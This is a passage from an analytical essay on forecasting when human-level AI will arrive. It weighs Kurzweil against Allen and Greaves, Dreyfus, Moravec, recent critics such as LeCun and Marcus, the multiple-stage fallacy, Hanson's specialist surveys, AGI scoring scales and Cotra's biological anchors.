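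Allen and Greaves don't estimate how strong the brake is. AI Impacts objects that their claims are purely qualitative, so even if progress is slow and much remains to be done, one can't tell whether it will fall short by a particular date. The biologist PZ Myers had already made a similar complaint about Kurzweil in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), writing that Kurzweil had no baseline for his exponential and no way to measure how much people know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how quickly they are learning it. Both complaints are fair, because the two sides disagree about how fast knowledge of the brain is growing and neither has measured it.

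The brake also applies less clearly to engineering than to neuroscience. An engineer can abandon a design that has become too complicated and try a simpler one, whereas a neuroscientist has to explain the brain as it is.

### Kurzweil's 2011 reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on 19 October 2011 with *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He said he had written the book to answer objections such as the claim that software was "stuck in the mud". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that sides mostly with Allen, reproduces long extracts from both articles.

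Allen and Greaves had written that laws drawn from past progress "work until they don't". Kurzweil compares his law to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He says technology projects are likewise unpredictable individually but predictable overall. That may be true, but a gas contains an enormous number of molecules whose deviations cancel out. Technology projects are far fewer, copy one another and compete for the same money, so one shock can affect them all. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that overall progress is predictable. To show that, Kurzweil needs a long record, which he has for price-performance but not for software.

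Kurzweil took his evidence that software improves exponentially from a report to the US president, which described progress on one production-planning problem over fifteen years. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, solving the problem would have taken 82 years. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times faster, so the speed of the algorithms had roughly doubled every year.

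The example shows that software improves, but people already knew how to solve that problem in 1988, however slowly. Allen and Greaves were asking about abilities for which nobody had a method at any speed. Making an existing method 43,000 times faster does not produce a method for those abilities. It helps only if slowness was the obstacle, as it was for the General Problem Solver.

Kurzweil also says that Allen and Greaves misdescribed his plan, which was to reverse-engineer the brain, not to simulate one that nobody understands. This plan avoids the objection to blind copying, but it still requires scientific work, which they had argued is slow. His main response is to claim that the brain is simpler than they think.

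### What the genome shows about the brain

The claim rests on Kurzweil's comparison of the genome with the brain's wiring, which Myers attacked in an article that Gizmodo carried in 2010. The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million. He has given several figures for the genome's size without repetition, including the hundred million bytes mentioned earlier, 23 million in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, and about 50 million in his 2010 exchange with Myers.

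A brain has about 100 trillion connections. Identifying which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so a full wiring list would need about 460 trillion bytes. That is roughly nine million times the size of the compressed genome, which is 50 million bytes. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections separately, and must contain rules that cells apply repeatedly, with chance and experience determining the rest. Kurzweil makes much the same point in Edge, describing the genome as specifying processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves.

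Kurzweil uses the calculation against a claim he attributes to Allen, that every structure and neural circuit is unique. The calculation refutes this claim if it means that the genome specifies each circuit separately. But the claim could also mean that the circuits of an adult brain differ from one another, and the calculation doesn't rule that out, because Kurzweil himself says that learning adds a great deal of information.

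Anatomy gives some support to the idea of repeated rules. In a passage that Myers quotes, Kurzweil says that the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers accepts that the cortex is built from similar elements but says that each cell differs in its branches and connections, and that a cortex of identical units would not work. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* also warns against judging the complexity of the rest of the brain by that of the cerebellum. Repetition reduces the number of different parts that researchers have to study, but they still have to work out what a billion of those parts do together.

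Myers's main objection is that the genome only starts a process to which later interactions keep adding information, so its size puts no upper limit on the complexity of the result. He says that counting the transistors in a processor does not show how little information it takes to create the operating systems and games that run on it.

The analogy is less damaging than it looks. Programmers write the games and load them onto the chip from outside, and the brain's nearest equivalent is experience, which Kurzweil counts separately and which a machine could also have. The seed argument works better as a version of the LessWrong reader's objection that a genome needs a cell to interpret it. The information needed to specify a newborn brain is at most:

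compressed genome + description of everything that reads and carries out its instructions

Kurzweil's 50 million bytes cover only the genome, not the cellular machinery needed to build a brain from it. In nature, that machinery already exists. A programmer would have to simulate how proteins fold and how growing neurons find their targets, or discover the brain's design some other way.

Even if the second term were small, a short design could still take a long time to find. Kurzweil has a good answer to people who say the brain is too complicated for anyone ever to understand. But a forecast for 2029 needs an answer to people who say the work will take longer than he thinks, and he offers very little to meet that objection.

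### Dreyfus and Moravec

Doubts of this kind are almost as old as AI research. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that programs did well in small artificial settings because their designers had already decided what mattered there. He said that people in everyday life rely on bodily skill and a feeling for what is relevant, which nobody can write out as facts and rules. He accused AI researchers of a first-step fallacy, in which they took an early success as progress along a continuous path to full intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

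The tree-climbing comparison is a good warning about trend extrapolation. Someone could record the height of every climb, fit a rising curve to the data and calculate a date for reaching the moon, with no sign in the data that trees stop growing. But the extrapolation is a fallacy only if progress does stop, and many small first steps have led to large advances, such as the Wright brothers' first powered flight, which lasted twelve seconds. A critic who uses Dreyfus's argument therefore has to name the obstacle that would stop progress towards human-level machine intelligence.

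Moravec, whose equations for runaway computing appear above, described one unsolved sub-problem in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Programs could already match adults at draughts and on some intelligence tests, but nobody could give a machine the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had produced abstract reasoning only recently. The brain therefore has elaborate machinery for seeing, which makes it feel effortless.

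If Moravec is right, people's sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to what will be difficult for machines, and success at chess or mathematics is little evidence of how close machines are to the remaining abilities. Critics face the same problem when they judge which of the missing abilities are the hard ones. Moravec thought that perception needed an enormous amount of computing and that faster machines would eventually supply it, so he took his own paradox as a reason to follow the hardware trend.

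### What critics say is missing in 2026

Today's critics mostly point to what large language models (LLMs) lack, rather than arguing that human-level machine intelligence requires understanding the brain first. LLMs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says the missing part is a world model, which predicts how the physical world will respond to an action. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that language, unlike the real world, had turned out to be easy for machines, which amounts to Moravec's paradox. He pointed out that nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

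LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, the company aims to build systems that understand the world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan. These systems would predict the important features of a scene and ignore unpredictable detail. LeCun says language models will keep getting more useful for writing code but will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he calls them a dead end.

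The driving example supports LeCun up to a point. As Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* explains, the teenager already knows what happens when a car hits a wall, and a machine without that knowledge may need millions of simulated miles. So the teenager has had about sixteen years of preparation as well as the driving lessons. A machine could perhaps get equivalent preparation from video, using methods much like today's. Kurzweil's target is any cognitive task an educated human can do, which may or may not include driving. LeCun needs to show that a machine that can't predict the physical world also can't do law, accounting or research.

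His other argument would apply to office work too. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance ε of being wrong, the probability that all n tokens are correct is (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. A system that tests its work and fixes the errors it finds can produce long, correct results despite a high error rate, as people do.

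Gary Marcus's chief worry is whether systems can do this reliably enough. A convincing demonstration doesn't settle the matter for him, because a system that succeeds nine times in ten cannot work unsupervised. He has argued for many years that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that they invent facts because they have no explicit model of what is true. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules.

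Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, argued in an October 2025 interview that each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. If each nine takes two years, a system that already looks impressive at 90% is still four years from 99.9%. He also said that models lacked continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn from new experience, and he put AGI about a decade away.

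Karpathy's tone soon changed. By that December he was comparing new coding agents to an earthquake in his profession, according to Twyman's personal newsletter, *Daily AI Report from D.C*. In October 2026 he estimated that some 5,000 people had access to unreleased systems that do in weeks what once took experts years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. That estimate is rough and hard for outsiders to check, but it is difficult to reconcile with a decade of slow work on every item of his earlier list.

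IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* reports that he finds the gains clearest in work with defined goals and checkable results. Programmers can test code and reject what fails, so they can use a system that is often wrong. Many other kinds of work have no such test, and Marcus's objection applies more strongly to them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers continual learning the main obstacle. In a 2025 essay he imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each plays once, makes mistakes and goes home, and the teacher writes better instructions for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would be good enough. Patel thinks people who use language models are in the teacher's position, because a model can read notes about its past mistakes but doesn't build skill from practice as an employee would.

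By November 2026 Patel was hosting a debate about much shorter timescales. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting rapid progress, and Ege Erdil, a more cautious researcher, disagreed over whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil thought this about 20% likely and put his median date for full automation at 2040. Yet Erdil also expected that in 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Folding laundry is one of the standard examples of Moravec's paradox, and he expected full automation to take another thirteen years after AI could do it, so his late date must depend on something other than simple movements.

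Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed give the most general reason why machines need continual learning. Their "big world hypothesis", set out in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is far more complex than any system or simulation of it, so whatever a system learns is an approximation that it has to keep updating. A model that stops learning when its training ends will always encounter situations that its training didn't cover. Frequent retraining might be enough for some jobs, but it would be a poor way to learn one employer's habits or one patient's history.

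But Sutton thinks the problem is solvable. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. He calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units so the network can go on learning. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

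Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a similar list of unsolved problems but gives a very early date for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and reasoning among them. In December 2025 he had thought AGI might be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. People who agree almost entirely on what is missing can still differ by a decade or more on when AGI will arrive.

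### The four premises

To get from a missing ability to a late date, a critic needs four premises:

1. Human-level intelligence requires the ability.
2. General methods, such as training larger networks on more data, will not produce it.
3. Research aimed specifically at it will not succeed before the date in question.
4. Nothing else can do the same job.

Showing that an ability is necessary for human-level intelligence proves little by itself, because laboratories might develop it directly, get it as a by-product of larger models, or find a substitute. A critic has to rule out all three possibilities, but only for one item on the list, even if researchers solve all the others.

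| Holder | What is missing | Premise the case most needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | A scientific understanding of cognition | That the understanding is necessary | Engineers can train capable systems without it |
| Dreyfus | Bodily skill and a sense of relevance | That general methods cannot produce them | He aimed the argument at hand-written rules, and trained networks don't depend on those |
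| LeCun | World models, persistent memory, planning | That larger language models will not produce them | He also needs slow progress on his own alternative to get a late date |
| Marcus | Reliability and explicit reasoning | That nothing else can make up for unreliable models | Tests and checking do so in some fields |
| Karpathy in October 2025 | Continual learning and reliability | That progress is slow | His own later account of coding agents |
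| Patel in 2025 | Continual learning | That notes and instructions are no substitute | Better notes or frequent retraining may be enough for many jobs |
| Sutton | Continual learning from experience | That training on human text will not produce it | He considers a central part of the problem curable |

Sutton and LeCun make a different argument from Allen and Greaves, although people often cite all four against early dates. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He objects to language models because they learn from people instead of from experience. If his approach or LeCun's succeeded quickly, human-level machines could arrive on Kurzweil's schedule by a route that neither Kurzweil nor the makers of language models expected.

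The premise about slow progress also becomes easier to satisfy as 2029 approaches. In 1999 a critic of that date had to believe that some necessary ability would remain unsolved after thirty years of work, whereas a critic in late 2026 only has to believe it will remain unsolved for a little over three more. Marcus can therefore predict no AGI by 2029 without believing that any of the missing parts will take decades. Allen and Greaves need a much stronger claim because they expected "a very long time".

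Critics usually say least about possible substitutes for the human abilities that machines lack. Allen and Greaves's example of the bird shows why they should say more. A complete account of how birds fly would have helped aircraft designers, but they managed without one by using fixed wings and propellers. A machine with excellent records that it could consult instantly might not need some of what human memory does. To rule this out, a critic has to identify a particular task at which such a machine would fail, as Patel tried to do with the saxophone.

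## Turning a list of missing abilities into a date

A critic who finds a task that no machine can do must still estimate when one will do it. Karpathy and Hassabis both named continual learning as a gap, but their dates for AGI were years apart. Forecasters have derived dates from lists of missing abilities by multiplying the probabilities of the remaining steps, asking specialists how far their subfields have come, or scoring machines on each ability and judging how hard the gaps will be to close.

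### Multiplying the steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in forecasting tournaments. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and took it to require machines at work on a large scale by 2043, not just a prototype.

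They listed ten things that must happen and estimated how likely each was by 2043 if the earlier ones happened. The last column shows the product of each row's probability and all those above it.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
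| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

Some of these figures are calculated from narrower probability estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment by war.

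The 16% for running costs lowers the overall probability the most. The paper estimates that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 5,000 times Kurzweil's 2001 figure, and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. It expects hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in fifteen years. The probability is as high as 16% only because the amount of computing an AGI needs is very uncertain, and could be thousands of times less than a brain uses.

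Most of the list is irrelevant to Kurzweil's claim, although the result is often quoted as a forecast about AGI in general. He predicts that a human-level machine will exist, which doesn't require robots, new chip factories or a wage of $25 an hour. For a machine that some laboratory could afford to run, only the first two rows matter much. The first gives a 60% chance by 2043, which falls to 24% if the machine must also learn faster than people do. Both figures are far higher than 0.4%, though neither supports Kurzweil's date of 2029.

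### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of any ten uncertain steps will produce a small number. If each step has a probability of 60%, the product is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether it is fair.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several stages are usually unreliable. His main example is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a probability of 50%, or about 2% for all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

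Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability for a late step should assume that every earlier step has succeeded, in which case the forecaster would have learned a great deal. If ten steps each have a 90% chance given the success of those before, the product is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, nearly sixty times the 0.6% that results from a 60% chance at each step.

A jump from 60% to 90% is legitimate when the steps share a cause. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy to build, with each step 95% likely to succeed, or hard, with each step 25% likely. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true should give any single step 60%. Ten successes in a row are practically impossible if AGI is hard, but have a 60% chance if it is easy, so the probability of all ten is about 30%. Each success is evidence that AGI is easy, so the conditional probability rises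 from 60% for the first step to 80% for the second, 90% for the third and eventually 95%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

He also says that forecasters overlook alternative routes. If a step can succeed in two independent ways, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 75%. The article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth of Silver's stages that the sixth, a convention fight, never took place.

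His last complaint is that people avoid giving probabilities near 100%, so a longer list of steps produces a lower overall probability. Someone who splits a 60% step into two and gives each half 60% has cut the estimate for that step to 36% without any new evidence.

These are mistakes in using the method, and the method is sound. For any three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), so a wrong answer must come from a wrong probability or an unnecessary step. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's analysis of cryonics an egregious case. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that Yudkowsky had described a way to get a predictive model wrong. A forecaster from the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, commented that the best forecasters there used the method all the time. This is only an anecdote, but Yudkowsky's case against the method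 in general rests on two examples, and nobody can check one of them yet.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the objection and claim to have avoided it. They raised their estimates of the risk of war and regulation because rivals and workers would feel threatened by AGI, and they assumed that factories and power plants would be built much faster than today. As a check, they filled in the same list for 2100 and got 41%. This shows that the framework can give a high answer when the steps are likely, but not that they adjusted the 2043 probabilities enough for how the steps depend on one another.

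The estimate for depressions apparently doesn't account for how investors would behave if machines were about to do nearly all work cheaply. It is based on one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10% chance over two decades, and on the assumption that half of such depressions would cause a fatal delay. But investors in that world would have an unusually strong reason to keep funding the machines. This mistake hardly matters, though, because removing all five kinds of derailment raises the overall probability only to 1.1%.

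The technical steps matter far more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that a reader would have to double every software and hardware probability, and also rule out deliberate slowdowns, to get slightly above 10%. They present this as a sign that their low estimate is robust. However, if the steps share a cause, such as an algorithm much more efficient than the brain, those probabilities would rise together. They suggest that anyone who thinks a group of steps will succeed or fail together should keep the lowest probability and set the rest to 100%. Doing this to the five technical steps leaves 16%, or 6% after the derailments. That is fifteen times the headline figure, but transformative AGI by 2043 still looks unlikely on their view of computing costs.

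The method gives the probability of success by a chosen deadline, so a forecaster who wants a date has to repeat it for other deadlines to find when the probability passes 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100, which puts that point after 2100.

### Asking specialists how far they have come

A forecaster can ask researchers about progress they have seen instead of guessing at inventions nobody has made. In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson describes doing this at an AI conference in 2012. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and he asked a few people with twenty years in the field what share of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered in that time. They agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10% and had noticed no acceleration. He kept asking specialists he met until 2017.

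If a field covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in n years, the rest will take n/f − n years at the same speed. A field that has covered 10% in 20 years would need another 180 years, or another 380 if it has covered only 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away at current rates, and maybe "a great many centuries". The table applies the formula to some of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

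| Subfield | Specialist and year | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Past human level 20 years earlier | 0 |
| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
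| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson sensibly asked about each area as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can always define an area around whatever succeeded. But he questioned only about fifteen people, mostly ones he happened to meet. The percentages also have no unit. A specialist who says a field has come 5% of the way is claiming to know how much work remains on problems nobody has solved, so the survey relies indirectly on the same judgement that makes bottom-up assessment difficult.

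The assumption of constant speed matters even more. Four of the nine specialists who commented on the pace thought progress was getting faster. If a field has come 5% of the way in twenty years and its speed doubles every decade, it will cover the remaining 95% in about 39 years, rather than the 380 it would need at constant speed. Hanson's extrapolation assumes that progress is not accelerating, which is the point Kurzweil and his critics disagree about.

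A forecaster then has to combine the subfields' finishing dates, which range in the table from the past to the distant future. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses the median subfield's date, 372 years from 2020. If human-level intelligence needs every one of these abilities, the forecast should instead use the slowest subfield's date, which would be thousands of years away. The separate dates are of little use, though, if one general method can improve many of the abilities together.

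In 2016 AI Impacts put a similar question to a larger group of machine-learning researchers, and the median extrapolation was only 36 years from 2020. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while answers from those with at least twenty implied 142, though only eight people were in the second group. The veterans may have been averaging a recent burst of progress with a slow start, or the newcomers may have overrated recent progress. The first explanation favours the earlier dates, because the veterans' average rate of progress would be too low if the burst continued. Two-thirds of all respondents did say that their subfield was speeding up.

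### Scoring abilities one by one

Testing machines directly avoids relying on memories of progress. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) devised the ten-part scale mentioned earlier, which compares machines with a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, and a machine that scores 100 counts as AGI. The scale doesn't measure physical skills or economic usefulness.

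*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses the scores to make a forecast. Adam Khoja, who had worked on the scale, and Laura Hiscott sort AI advances into three types: ordinary research and engineering; "standard breakthroughs" like the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024; and paradigm shifts as large as pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They then ask which type of advance each gap requires.

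| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What Khoja and Hiscott think the gap needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Little or nothing |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nothing |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nothing |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | A standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
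| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Ordinary engineering |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The scores cast doubt on Hanson's extrapolation. Cardie's 2013 answer implied human-level language processing around 2093, but GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in 2025. Researchers in the 1990s meant more by language processing than an educated adult's reading and writing, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of nearly seventy years.

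Khoja and Hiscott classify a gap as an ordinary engineering problem mostly because newer models have been closing it. On part of a spatial-reasoning test called SPACE, for example, the score rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. For hallucination, which falls under memory retrieval, they note that Anthropic's models already invented facts much less often than OpenAI's.

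Long-term memory storage, which amounts to continual learning, is the exception. A long conversation only gives a model more working memory, so Khoja and Hiscott think closing this gap will take a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Each ability is worth ten points, so a model that scored zero on storage and full marks on everything else would total 90%. To pass 95%, it would need more than half the storage points, so Khoja's forecast depended on a breakthrough that hadn't yet happened. A straight line through the GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals also reaches 95% around September 2028. But storage contributed nothing to the rise between the two models, so we can't use the line to predict when the storage gap will close.

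The forecast also requires every gap to close, which means multiplying their probabilities, although Khoja and Hiscott don't show this calculation. Suppose each of the six gaps they assign to ordinary engineering has an independent 95% chance of closing by the end of 2028. The chance that all six close is 0.95⁶, or 74%. For the overall probability to be 50%, the memory breakthrough would need a 68% chance of arriving by then. That may be reasonable, but they give no data on how often such breakthroughs happen or how long laboratories usually work before making one.

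### Whether the score measures the distance left

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving the ten abilities equal weight. A machine loses ten points for scoring zero on either speed or storage, but he argues that a slow machine can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He suggests basing the weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people.

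Reynolds's sample weights give reasoning 14% and storage only 7%, so GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64%, even though he changed the weights because it completely lacks storage. The problem probably comes from using human data. Nearly everyone can form lasting memories, so comparing ordinary people can't show what happens to a mind that can't form any. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and wants researchers to weaken one ability in a machine and measure the damage to the others. He also proposes testing models again after a delay, since an ability that disappears overnight shouldn't earn full marks.

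Changing the weights moves GPT-5 by only seven points. Changing how the scores are combined makes a far bigger difference. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average lets strength in one area make up for total failure in another, and replaces it with a family of means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores, and a lower p makes weak abilities count for more. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even further. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% (one point above the total given earlier) to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

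Fourati is right about the danger of averages, but his numbers are less reliable than they look. Any list that contains a zero has a geometric mean of zero, so he gets 16% for GPT-5 by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times larger, the geometric mean would double to about 32%, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. If it were a thousand times smaller, the result would be 8%, with no change in GPT-5's abilities in either case. Raising the storage score from 0 to 30% would add three points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean to about 55%.

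Neither kind of mean is quite right for forecasting. If human-level intelligence needs all ten abilities, it arrives when the last of them does, and progress on the other nine can't bring that date forward unless it helps with the last. Khoja and Hiscott concede that a system may be limited by its weakest ability. An average of 57%, or even 90%, can hide a zero in a necessary ability. Above 95%, no ability can be at zero, although a model could still pass that mark with barely half of what it needs in one of them. Khoja's threshold is therefore a fairly good target, but the current total is little help in estimating how long it will take to reach.

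Someone still has to sort the gaps into categories before the solutions exist. For most abilities, Khoja and Hiscott can base this on recent improvement, but not for understanding how the physical world behaves, the gap that LeCun considers fundamental. On IntPhys 2, a test of judging whether events in a video are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott nevertheless say that ordinary engineering might bring large gains, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. If LeCun is right, that gap belongs in a different category, and the date changes as a result.

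GPT-4's scores suggest how such judgements might have gone in 2023. It scored zero for reasoning, vision, hearing and memory storage, and GPT-5 improved on the first three within two and a half years. Reasoning is the most encouraging case for Khoja, because a single standard breakthrough in 2024 accounted for much of the improvement. Vision and hearing are weaker evidence, since much of their gain came from adding support for images and sound. Memory storage remained at zero, and Khoja now expects a breakthrough to supply it.

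Scores for newer models would help test the forecast, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Marcus, who predicts no AGI by 2029, also worked on the scale, so he and Khoja disagree about the date but share a definition and a list of missing abilities.

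## Models that join a trend to a list of requirements

Kurzweil measured how fast computing was growing but never worked out how much training a human-level machine would need. Khoja and Hiscott listed what machines lack but had no data on how often breakthroughs occur. Since 2020, several forecasters have tried to combine the two approaches, reasoning that a trend gives a date only once someone has specified the level it must reach. They state a requirement in a measurable unit, estimate how fast AI is approaching it, and calculate when AI will meet it.

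The calculation is the earlier doubling-time formula rewritten for yearly growth. With R as the requirement, C as the present level and g as the yearly growth factor, the crossing time in years is:

t = log(R/C)/log(g)

A 10,000-fold gap closes in 6.6 years if growth is fourfold a year, and in 3.7 years if it is twelvefold a year. Forecasters disagree about how large the gap is and whether the growth rate will hold.

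### Cotra's biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her target was "transformative AI", which, unlike Kurzweil's target, requires a specific economic effect. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

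Cotra used the human brain as her yardstick. In a separate 2020 report, her colleague Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on how much computing a brain does. Estimates based on the activity of neurons and their connections mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Kurzweil's 2001 figure lies near the top of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, a difference that fourfold growth a year would cover in 6.6 years.

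A figure per second describes the machine needed to run a mind. Cotra wanted to know how much computing it would take to train one, and nobody had an obvious way to count that. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the six candidate answers, or anchors, that she averaged:

| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
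| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with brain-like processing power but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
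| Evolution | The computation of animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs by age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' creations are usually less efficient than nature's. Another reason is that a low figure would have made it quite likely that systems on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, were already transformative, which they weren't.

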